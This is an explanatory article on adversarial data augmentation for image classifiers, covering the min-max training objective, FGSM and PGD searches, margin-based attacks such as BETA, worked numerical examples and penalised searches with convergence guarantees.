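# Adversarial data augmentation: training on worst-case examples found by gradient ascent

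## What is a worst-case training point, and why train on one?

Adversarial data augmentation trains a machine-learning model on altered copies of its training data, using a search to choose alterations that make the model perform badly. Researchers developed the method between 2013 and 2017 while working on image classifiers. Many people use it to keep a model accurate when somebody tampers with the input. Others hope that training on hard cases will improve accuracy on ordinary ones. Nearly all of its techniques come from ordinary training.

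### Moving the input instead of the weights

A classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which textbooks write together as $\theta$. It takes an input $x$, for instance the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible label. A loss function scores that answer against the true label $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label, so it sits near zero for a confident correct answer and climbs without limit as that probability shrinks. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over the $N$ examples in the training set:

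$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{loss}(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The risk is the expected loss on new data from the same source. Nobody can compute it, so the training program minimises the average loss over known examples instead, using gradient descent. An algorithm called backpropagation computes how fast the loss changes with each weight. The program then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this on the next batch of examples.

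The loss depends on the input as well as on the weights, so backpropagation can also compute the gradient with respect to the input. For an image, this gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each pixel got brighter. Anyone with access to the model can therefore hold the weights fixed and use gradient ascent to change the image in ways that increase the loss. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) present an attack on a classifier this way in their lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*. The predicted label often changes even though the image looks the same to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported this effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and gave the name adversarial examples to inputs that the model misclassifies even though they differ almost imperceptibly from ones it classifies correctly.

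Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, show this with a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If no input may change by more than $\epsilon$, the most effective way to raise the output is to shift every input by exactly $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have average size $m$, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$. For a fixed $\epsilon$, the effect therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels in an image. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. This is probably not a complete explanation, since later experiments found adversarial perturbations that point partly against the gradient, but it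 explains why a single step of gradient ascent does so much damage.

### How far a point may move

Without a limit, gradient ascent could turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8, which would make the label wrong and the example useless for training. The search must therefore stay inside a perturbation set, the set of allowed changes $\delta$ to an input.

Most work measures the size of $\delta$ in one of two ways. The max norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a limit of $\epsilon$ lets every pixel change at once, each by at most $\epsilon$. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it lets a few pixels change a lot if the rest hardly change. For example, in an image of 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a Euclidean norm of 2.8. A limit of 2.8 would also allow seven pixels to change from black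 to white. Other sets are possible, and the lecture notes mention small rotations and shifts, and all images that produce similar activity in a hidden layer of some reference network.

The altered picture keeps the label of the original, whatever the set. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as replacing the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points. The rule is reasonable for very small changes, because an 8-bit image discards any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to one. In practice, researchers use much larger changes. On MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.25$ on the 0-to-1 scale because the images are close to pure black and white and people can still read them after such a change.

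The perturbation size $\epsilon$ has an upper limit, and researchers have exceeded it. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) reported 70% accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.7$ in *Understanding Adversarial Training*. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label. The 70% came from testing against a weak attack. The perturbation set is an assumption about which changes preserve an input's meaning. A person has to make that assumption, and the training procedure cannot detect whether it is wrong.

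### The min-max objective

With a perturbation set $\Delta$ in hand, the ERM formula needs one addition:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \text{loss}(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For a training example $x_i$ with label $y_i$, each altered version $x_i + \delta$ that the perturbation set allows has some loss under the current weights. The "max" takes the highest of these losses, and the altered input where it occurs is the worst-case training point. The sum and the $1/N$ average the highest losses over the training set, which gives the worst-case loss. The "min" on the far left selects the weights that make this average as low as possible. If $\Delta$ contains only the zero change, the highest loss is just the loss on the original example, and the formula reduces to ERM.

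The maximization comes after the weights are set, so the weights must perform well under whatever change is worst for them in particular. A fixed list of altered images would not be enough, because the worst points change when the weights do. Training therefore alternates between an inner search and an outer step. The inner search runs gradient ascent on the inputs with the weights frozen, and the outer step runs gradient descent on the weights at the points the search found.

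For logistic regression, a linear model that separates two classes, the inner search is unnecessary. Write the labels as $+1$ and $-1$, the weights as $w$ and the constant term as $b$. The worst change allowed by the max norm cuts the model's margin by exactly $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the worst-case loss at a point is

$$\log\left(1 + \exp\left(\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x + b)\right)\right)$$

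This looks a lot like weight decay, the common practice of adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. But Goodfellow and colleagues note that the penalty here is inside the loss and fades away once the model classifies a point with a wide margin, while weight decay keeps penalizing large weights. When they applied weight decay to the first layer of a neural network on MNIST, a coefficient of 0.0025 was enough to leave training stuck above 5% error, though the same type of network trained well on worst-case points with $\epsilon = 0.25$.

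Deep networks have no such formula. For them, the objective is attractive because a worst-case loss close to zero would guarantee that no allowed change can fool the model on those examples. Gradient ascent gives a weaker result. It finds a bad point, but not necessarily the worst one, so the loss there is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

### Why not crops, flips or noise?

Training on altered copies of images was routine in computer vision long before adversarial augmentation. Programs crop images at random, mirror them and shift them by a few pixels. Mądry and colleagues observe in their lecture notes that such augmentation replaces the maximum in the min-max objective above with an average over random transformations.

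The purpose also differs. A shifted photograph of a cat is added to imitate the test set, which may well contain such an image. Worst-case points are unlikely to occur naturally, and are added to expose the model's errors. Szegedy and colleagues also argued that ordinary deformations are statistically inefficient, because the copies of an image closely resemble one another and come from the same distribution throughout training, whatever the model has already learned. They wanted a scheme that adapts to the model's current weaknesses, and compared it to hard-negative mining, which collects examples that a vision system gets wrong and trains it further on them. The two kinds of augmentation can be combined. Mądry and colleagues kept random crops and flips when they trained on worst-case points, and Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat generic and adversarial augmentation as parts of one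 toolkit in their survey, *Adversarial Training*.

Although the model should give the same answer everywhere within $\epsilon$ of a training point, sampling random points from that region is a poor substitute for searching for the worst one. Noise with zero mean and no correlation between pixels has, on average, zero dot product with any fixed direction, including the one that increases the loss most. In the linear model, with 784 inputs and weights all of size $m$, the worst change moves the output by $784\,\epsilon m$. If each pixel instead changes by $\epsilon$ with a random sign, the contributions mostly cancel and the output typically moves by $\sqrt{784}\,\epsilon m$, or $28\,\epsilon m$, and half the time this movement makes the example easier.

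Goodfellow and colleagues ran the comparison on MNIST with maxout networks, a type of neural network. They attacked each network with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single uphill step of size $\epsilon$ along the sign of the input gradient. A network with ordinary training got 89.4% of the attacked images wrong. Training with $\pm\epsilon$ noise on every pixel left the error at 86.2%, and training with noise drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ left it at 90.4%, so noise gave essentially no protection. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error to 17.9%. That figure is weak evidence of resistance to stronger attacks, because the training and test attacks were the same, but this doesn't affect the finding that noise failed.

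Szegedy and colleagues had seen the same asymmetry when they attacked trained networks. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in two small MNIST networks, and at 0.3 it caused errors on about 5% of images. Changes found by search, with an average size of only about 0.06, made both networks misclassify every image.

### Where the formulation came from

Minimising a maximum is an old idea in statistics. MacTutor's biography, *Abraham Wald*, traces the definition of minimax decision rules to a paper Wald published in 1939. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) calls a decision rule minimax if its highest risk, over all the probability distributions that might be the true one, is as low as possible. He thought this a reasonable choice when the experimenter has no prior probabilities, and interpreted the problem as a zero-sum game between two players. Wald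 took the maximum over possible distributions, not over small changes to a data point.

Robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics, describes uncertain data by a set of possible values instead of a probability distribution, and looks for the solution that performs best under the worst value in the set. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) dates the first published study to 1973. In *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) credit work by Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and El Ghaoui in the late 1990s with making the field active, and stress that much of its appeal lay in problems that computers could solve efficiently. The corresponding problems for neural networks generally lack this advantage.

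In deep learning, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to each image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They used a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS and repeated the search to balance the size of the change against its effect. This was slow, but they were able to train a small MNIST network on a constantly refreshed pool of such examples. Its test error was below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% for dropout, which switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers.

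FGSM reduced the search to one extra pass through the network. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that training on its output could be read as a game against an adversary or as minimising a worst-case error, but they had arrived at the procedure by other means. Two groups made the objective explicit in November 2015. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, objected that earlier methods were heuristics with no analysis showing that the resulting classifiers were robust, and started from the min-max problem instead. Shaham and colleagues reached the same formula from robust optimisation. Both groups settled for one quick step for the inner search.

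In 2017, Mądry and colleagues tackled the inner problem more thoroughly. They called the objective a saddle-point problem and searched with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small uphill steps and returns to the perturbation set after each. On MNIST, with $\epsilon = 0.3$, their network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, while a normally trained network fell to 6.4% under the weaker FGSM attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, their network kept 45.8% accuracy under the strongest attack, with each colour value allowed to move by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Those networks are tiny by present standards and the results are dated, but Zhao and colleagues still wrote the objective in the same form in 2024.

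### Two aims under one formula

The "adversary" in adversarial data augmentation is a search that uses the model's own gradient, not a second network. The name can cause confusion with generative adversarial networks, in which a second network learns to produce artificial data that the first cannot tell from real data.

Shaham and colleagues expected two benefits from training on worst-case points. Adversarial examples lie close to real ones, so a model that is stable around its training points should be harder to attack. And if most test points lie close to training points of the same class, that stability should also reduce errors on ordinary test data. Older results from statistics gave them some reason to expect the second benefit. In ridge regression, for example, fitting a line with a penalty on large coefficients gives the same answer as fitting it without the penalty but assuming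 the worst small error in the data, so guarding against a worst case can be equivalent to preventing overfitting.

The two benefits need separate measurements. Robust accuracy is accuracy on test inputs altered by a stated attack, and clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs. On MNIST, the FGSM training used by Goodfellow and colleagues gave their network some resistance to attack and also cut its error on clean images from 0.94% to 0.84%. On CIFAR-10, training against PGD raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Researchers who pursue robust accuracy by making new worst-case points at every step call the method adversarial training. Adversarial data augmentation is a wider term that also covers the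 work of people who care about accuracy on ordinary images and would never accept an eight-point loss there.

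## How does gradient ascent find a worst-case point?

With the weights frozen, the inner search optimises only the input. Under the max norm, the perturbation set is a box. For a 784-pixel image, this box has $2^{784}$ corners, roughly $10^{236}$, which is too many to check. Gradient ascent instead uses only the slope of the loss at each point it visits, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network to compute.

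### One step: FGSM

Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, computed at the original image. For small changes,

$$\text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx \text{loss}(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

FGSM uses this approximation throughout the box. The best change is then $\delta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$, as for a linear model with weights $g$. Under the approximation, this change raises the loss by $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, which is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries.

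Under the max norm, a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as a very sensitive one, because moving one pixel doesn't limit how far the others can move. Under the Euclidean norm, moving one pixel farther leaves less room for the others, so the best step runs along $g$ with length $\epsilon$, and the predicted rise in loss is $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) gives the general rule that the predicted rise equals $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual of the max norm is the sum of absolute values, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

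For logistic regression, FGSM finds the exact worst point. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m = y(w^\top x + b)$ is the margin, so the worst point is the one that reduces the margin most. That point is the corner $\delta = -\epsilon\,y\,\text{sign}(w)$, which reduces the margin by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. The input gradient is $-y\,w/(1+e^{m})$. Because $1/(1+e^m)$ is always positive, the gradient has the same sign pattern everywhere in the box, and one signed step reaches that corner. The loss is curved, so FGSM's linear approximation slightly misestimates how much the loss rises, but this doesn't change which corner is worst. Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, FGSM raised the error rate to 99%.

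In a deep network, the gradient changes direction inside the box, so a single step can miss most of the possible increase in loss. Mądry and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. The single step of FGSM reduced its accuracy to 32.7%, while seven smaller steps reduced it to 4.1%. The error of the linear approximation also depends on how the network was trained. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measured the gap between the loss and its linear approximation inside the box, and found it about a hundred times larger in networks trained with one or two search steps than in those trained with four or more. Single-step training can therefore undermine the linear approximation it relies on, sometimes quite suddenly.

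### Several steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent recomputes the gradient as it goes. (The name comes from descent on the negative of the loss. On the loss itself, it is ascent.) With step size $\alpha$ and $T$ steps, the procedure is:

1. Pick a random starting point in the box by changing each pixel by an amount drawn uniformly from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point.
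3. Move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project back: cut any total change larger than $\epsilon$ down to $\epsilon$, and bring any pixel outside the legal brightness range back into it.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 until $T$ steps are done.
6. Optionally, restart from other random points and keep the worst result.

Lines 2 to 4 fit in one formula, where $\Pi$ stands for the projection:

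$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Projection onto a box clips each pixel separately, which takes almost no computation. If the limit is on Euclidean distance, projection scales down the whole change until it fits. A penalised search needs no projection, because it replaces the hard limit with a penalty that grows with distance from the original example.

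The steps must add up to more than $\epsilon$, or a search that starts near the original image cannot reach the edge of the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, where $\epsilon$ was 0.3, and seven steps of 2 on CIFAR-10, where $\epsilon$ was 8. More recent settings are similar. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used 20 steps of $\epsilon/4$ on small images of clothing and found that the loss levelled off before the last step.

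Restarting gradient ascent from several random points helps an attacker more than it helps training. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 93.2% accuracy against a single run of 40 steps, 90.4% against the worst of 20 such runs, and about a percentage point less when each of the 20 runs had 100 steps. They did not use restarts during training, because each image gets a new random start on every pass through the data.

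Like FGSM, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, which discards all information about which pixels matter most. Mądry and colleagues kept the sign because it makes the step size easier to choose. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared the sign with the raw gradient on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, tuning the step size for each. After seven steps, the signed search had lowered accuracy to 43.2% and pushed 86.9% of pixels to the edge of the box, while the raw gradient had lowered accuracy to 44.5%, with 59.1% of pixels at the edge. They attribute the raw gradient's weaker result partly to clipping, which erases the differences in size that a raw gradient carries. When they accumulated the change unclipped and clipped only the copy fed to the network, the raw gradient did slightly better than the sign, lowering accuracy to 42.9%. So the sign isn't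 essential, but the choice made little difference on this network.

The fixed step size can also make the search cycle. If the loss keeps rising towards a point outside the box, the search can repeatedly overshoot along the boundary and end up alternating between the same two points. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) found that this happens often when a model resists the attack. After PGD's random start, the current point fully determines the next one, so a search that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same path for ever. Stopping at the first repeat doesn't change whether the attack succeeds, and it saved up to 96% of the computation.

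Doldo and colleagues also report that the number of steps needed varies widely between images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a network without any defence misclassified the typical image after three steps of $\epsilon/4$, before any pixel had changed by the full $\epsilon$ allowed. Some images take thousands of steps. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) offers a partial explanation for slow searches. The distance PGD covers depends on the direction of its steps as well as their length, so twenty steps that keep reversing can end up closer to the start than five in similar directions.

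The obvious remedy is to adjust the step size during the search. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD, which starts with steps of $2\epsilon$. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the search has stalled, then returns to the best point found so far. Across 43 models, Auto-PGD lowered average robust accuracy to 54.00%, a small improvement over the 54.84% reached by the most effective fixed-step version.

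### One full turn of the loop

We can follow the inner search and the outer step by hand in a model with two inputs. This example uses logistic regression with weights $w = (2, -1)$ and no constant term, a training point $x = (1, 1)$ with label $+1$, and $\epsilon = 0.25$.

The margin is $2 - 1 = 1$ and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-1}) = 0.313$. The input gradient is $-0.269 \times (2, -1) = (-0.538,\ 0.269)$, where $0.269 = 1/(1+e^1)$ is the model's probability for the wrong label. The gradient's first component is negative and its second is positive, so FGSM lowers the first input by 0.25 and raises the second by the same amount. The worst point is therefore $(0.75,\ 1.25)$. The margin there is $1.5 - 1.25 = 0.25$, a fall of 0.75, which equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.25 \times 3$. The loss rises by 0.26 to 0.576, compared with a rise of 0.20 under the linear approximation.

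The outer step then moves the weights downhill on the loss at the worst point, with the input held at $(0.75, 1.25)$ as if it were an ordinary training example. (The worst point depends on the weights, but Danskin's theorem justifies ignoring this under conditions that hold here.) The probability of the wrong label is now $1/(1+e^{0.25}) = 0.438$, so a step of size 1 adds $0.438 \times (0.75, 1.25)$ to the weights, making them $(2.33, -0.45)$. The worst-case margin rises from 0.25 to 1.18.

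The same step on the clean point $(1, 1)$ would have added 0.269 to both weights and lifted the worst-case margin only to 0.79. Much of this difference has nothing to do with where the worst point lies. Its loss is higher, so its gradient is larger and the weights move further. If the clean step is stretched until it is as long as the other, the gap nearly closes:

| Weight update | New weights | Margin at $(1,1)$ | Worst-case margin |
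|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.00, −1.00) | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Step on the worst point | (2.33, −0.45) | 1.88 | 1.18 |
| Step on the clean point | (2.27, −0.73) | 1.54 | 0.79 |
| Clean step, stretched to equal length | (2.45, −0.55) | 1.90 | 1.15 |

The remaining difference comes from the direction of the step. The clean step leaves the sum of the absolute weights at 3, so the attacker can still reduce the margin by 0.75. The step on the worst point shrinks that sum to 2.78, which limits the reduction to 0.70. This effect is minor in two dimensions but matters much more in an image with thousands of pixels, because the damage grows with the number of weights.

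If the loop keeps running, the second weight reaches $-0.16$ after one more step and $+0.04$ after two. This change of sign moves the worst point from $(0.75, 1.25)$ to $(0.75, 0.75)$. A program that stored the original worst point and kept training on it would from then on be using the wrong corner.

### How much does the starting point matter?

In the two-input example, the search can end at only one point, but a deep network's loss has many local maxima inside the box, and gradient ascent climbs to one near its starting point. Earlier researchers expected these maxima to make the inner problem intractable, which is partly why they settled for a single linearised step.

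Mądry and colleagues took five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random points in the box until the loss stopped rising. They did this on networks with ordinary training and on adversarially trained ones. For any given example and network, the final losses fell within a narrow range without outliers. The whole range was much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

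The runs ended at different points. The distances between these points were close to those expected between random points in the box, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along a straight line from one maximum to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. These results suggest that the loss has a great many separate peaks of nearly equal height, spread throughout the box.

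If the peaks are about equally high, it hardly matters which one a search climbs, so one run from a random start is good enough for training. Mądry and colleagues also conjectured that no gradient-based attack will find much higher losses than PGD. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every such attack.

The experiment can't rule out a much higher peak that few starting points lead to, as they acknowledge. If a higher peak attracted 0.003% of starting points, 100,000 runs would still miss it about one time in 20, and they would probably miss one that attracted far fewer. In a space of several hundred dimensions, a region can take up a tiny fraction of the volume and still be easy to reach for somebody who knows where to look. The experiment also covered only five examples.

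On other networks, the success of gradient ascent depends more on where it starts. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) examined defences that need little computation and penalise a network's logits, the raw class scores that are converted into probabilities. An MNIST network trained with one of these penalties kept 70.6% accuracy against PGD with the usual 40 small steps. Its accuracy fell to 39.0% against 200 larger steps, and to 5.0% when they took the worst of 10,000 restarts for each image. On a network with a related penalty, they plotted the final losses from 10,000 starts and found images for which only a good starting point led to an error. The penalties had made the loss surface bumpy enough to trap PGD, but the networks were barely more robust than undefended ones.

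Adversarially trained networks held up much better. The accuracy of one fell from 95.2% under the usual search to 92.7% with more and larger steps, and to 88.0% with 10,000 restarts. So even on the kind of network for which the clustering was reported, nearly 5% of the test images were classified correctly after one strong run but misclassified after another. The loss values can still be clustered, because a small difference in loss can decide whether an image near the boundary between two classes is misclassified. But similar losses are weaker evidence of a finished search than they seem.

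### Is cross-entropy the right thing to maximise?

An attacker wants the model to misclassify the input, but gradient ascent can't maximize classification error directly, because the error is constant except at the boundary between classes, where it jumps. The attacker instead maximizes cross-entropy loss, which has a useful gradient. With two classes, this loss exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ exactly when the model gives the wrong label the higher probability.

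With more than two classes, the cross-entropy loss does not always determine whether a prediction is correct. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) work out the limits in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*. A wrong prediction can have a loss as low as $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, when the true label narrowly loses to a single rival. A correct prediction among $K$ classes can have a loss of almost $\log K$, when the true label narrowly beats all the others at once. For ten classes, $\log K$ is 2.30, so a prediction with a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 could be right or wrong.

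Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) based their criticism of standard adversarial training on this gap in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. Suppose the search can reach two altered versions of an image in a ten-class problem. For the first, the model gives the true label a probability of 0.11, one other label 0.09, and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The prediction is correct, and the loss is $-\log 0.11 = 2.21$. For the second, the model gives the true label 0.49 and one other label 0.51, so the prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. A search that maximises cross-entropy would return the first version, even though the model classifies it correctly.

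Robey and colleagues also show such a case in a small linear classifier, where the whole search can be done by hand. The classifier has two inputs and three classes, with scores $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The input is $(0, -1)$, where the scores are $(1, 0, 0)$ and the first class is correct. Within a Euclidean distance of 0.8, the cross-entropy is highest straight up from the input, at $(0, -0.2)$, where the scores are $(0.2, 0, 0)$. The first class has lost most of its lead over both rivals there, but it still wins. A diagonal move of the same length reaches $(0.57, -0.43)$, where the scores are about $(0.43, -0.57, 0.57)$ and the third class wins. The loss is 0.97 at the correct prediction and 0.92 at the wrong one. More steps or restarts would not help, because the search has already found the point with the highest loss, and the classifier is still correct there.

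If the true maximum of the cross-entropy in the box is below 0.693, every prediction in the box is correct, so driving the worst-case loss low enough does guarantee robustness on the training points. Robey and colleagues therefore go somewhat too far when they conclude that training on points found with cross-entropy does not guarantee any gain in robustness, an argument that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats. In practice, however, networks that misclassify half of all attacked images have losses far above that level, and gradient ascent finds only a lower bound on the maximum. At such losses, a lower worst-case cross-entropy does not always mean fewer errors under attack. Le and colleagues prove that a model that is wrong nearly everywhere under attack can have a lower worst-case cross-entropy than a model that is never wrong.

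Croce and Hein describe a separate, numerical weakness of cross-entropy. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the loss becomes tiny. In logistic regression with a margin of 110, the factor $1/(1+e^{m})$ is about $10^{-48}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD does not move. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero for this reason. Dividing the model's scores by a constant made PGD work again without changing any predictions.

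There is some evidence that the loss is a poor gauge of progress even when there are no numerical problems. In Durgule's experiments, adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies had much the same average loss curve during an attack. The number of steps before the first wrong prediction distinguished the networks better. The networks were very small, so the result is only suggestive.

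### Maximising the margin

The alternative is to search for the quantity that decides the prediction. For each wrong class $j$, Robey and colleagues define the negative margin

$$M_j(x) = \text{score}_j(x) - \text{score}_y(x)$$

which is positive exactly when class $j$ beats the true class $y$. Their method, BETA (short for best targeted attack), runs a separate gradient search for every wrong class, pushing up $M_j$ inside the perturbation set, and then keeps the point with the largest negative margin of all. If that value is positive, the point is misclassified. If it is zero or below and each search really found its maximum, no point in the set can give a rival class a higher score. In a deep network, of course, the searches may still stop at local maxima.

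The outer step still minimises cross-entropy at the point found. This is a sound choice for the trainer because cross-entropy divided by $\log 2$ is an upper bound on the error (1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one), so minimising it lowers a bound on the number of errors. Raising that bound doesn't guarantee more errors, so the attacker maximises a different quantity. One side's gain is then no longer exactly the other's loss, hence the term "non-zero-sum game" in the title.

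The margin works well as an attack objective. Robey and colleagues ran 30 steps of BETA on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models then available and compared the results with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard ensemble of four strong attacks, two of which are versions of Auto-PGD. The robust accuracies differed by between 0.03 and 0.17 percentage points, and BETA was 5.11 times faster on average. BETA probably does well mostly because it targets one class at a time. A targeted version of Auto-PGD, which does the same with a similar loss, matched or slightly outperformed BETA on all nine models.

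Margin losses were already known to strengthen attacks. In Croce and Hein's comparison across 43 models, switching fixed-step PGD from cross-entropy to the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival lowered average robust accuracy from 54.84% to 50.42%, about five times the drop achieved by the adaptive step size. They also proposed dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that scaling a model's scores cannot mask its gradients.

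Le and colleagues provide a more recent comparison, with one adversarially trained network per dataset. The cross-entropy column is for Auto-PGD, and the margin column for an existing attack that searches for the smallest margin:

| Test set | Classes | Clean accuracy | Cross-entropy search | Margin search | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 84.59% | 58.39% | 56.01% | 55.54% |
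| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 65.45% | 33.55% | 27.90% | 27.68% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 52.92% | 29.36% | 25.66% | 25.26% |

The margin search comes within half a point of AutoAttack on all three datasets and takes 2 to 5 minutes, compared with 45 to 104 for AutoAttack. The cross-entropy search overestimates robustness by 3 to 6 points. The theoretical gap between $\log 2$ and $\log K$ widens with the number of classes, which fits the error being smallest on CIFAR-10. But the error is larger on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, which has more classes, so the number of classes can't be the whole explanation.

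The case for using the margin in training is weaker. Robey and colleagues trained a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step BETA and PGD searches and tested it with Auto-PGD. At the checkpoints that performed best on held-out data, the two methods were nearly tied in robust accuracy, with 44.32% for BETA and 44.36% for PGD. BETA had higher clean accuracy, at 85.4% against 83.7%.

BETA's advantage was clearer at the end of training. By then the PGD-trained network had lost some robust accuracy, a common problem called robust overfitting, while BETA's had barely changed. The size of the advantage depends on the attack used for testing. Under ten-step PGD, final robust accuracy was 45.39% for BETA and 39.90% for PGD training, but under Auto-PGD it was 44.12% and 42.62%. Auto-PGD is normally the stronger attack, so it is odd that the PGD-trained network did better against it than against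 ten-step PGD, and the larger gap deserves some caution.

BETA takes far more computation than PGD, as Robey and colleagues acknowledge. It runs one search per wrong class, which means nine searches for each CIFAR-10 image, so ten steps of BETA need 90 gradient computations where PGD needs ten. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it would need 999 searches per image at every training step. BETA is fast only in comparison with AutoAttack, which nobody runs inside a training loop. Le and colleagues keep the computation manageable in their own margin-based search by trying only the wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image: three for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 and ten for ImageNet. However, the search will miss an error if the class that outscores the correct one inside the box was not among those tried.

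## When is the search guaranteed to succeed?

Gradient ascent reliably finds the highest point of a function with a single peak. The loss of a deep network inside a box can have many peaks, so none of the searches described so far is certain to find the worst point. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, obtained a guarantee by changing the function being maximized. They replaced the hard limit on how far an input may move with a penalty for movement, which they subtracted from the loss.

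### A price on movement

Write $z_0$ for a training example, $z$ for an altered version with the same label, and $c(z, z_0)$ for the cost of moving from one to the other. The penalised search looks for

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta, z_0) = \max_z \left[\text{loss}(\theta, z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0)\right]$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the penalty for moving $z$ away from $z_0$. A larger $\gamma$ keeps $z$ closer to $z_0$ and so gives less robustness. The outer step minimises the average of $\phi_\gamma$ over the training set, whereas ERM minimises the average loss. In the formulas below, $c$ is half the squared Euclidean distance.

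The penalty also changes the shape of the function being maximized. Suppose the loss is smooth with constant $L$, meaning that moving the input a distance $d$ changes the input gradient by at most $Ld$. The loss then curves upwards at a rate of at most $L$ in any direction, and subtracting the penalty adds downward curvature of exactly $\gamma$ in every direction. If $\gamma$ is larger than $L$, the penalized loss is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least $\gamma - L$. It then has exactly one peak, and gradient ascent with a suitable step size closes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to that peak at every step.

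For example, if the input is a single number $z$ with loss $z^2/2$, then $L = 1$. With $z_0 = 1$ and $\gamma = 3$, the search maximises $z^2/2 - 3(z-1)^2/2$, whose slope is $3 - 2z$. The peak is at $z = 1.5$, where the loss is 1.125, up from 0.5 at $z_0$. Subtracting the penalty of 0.375 gives a penalised value of 0.75. Gradient ascent from $z_0$ with step size 0.25 gives 1.25, 1.375 and 1.4375, halving the distance to the peak at each step.

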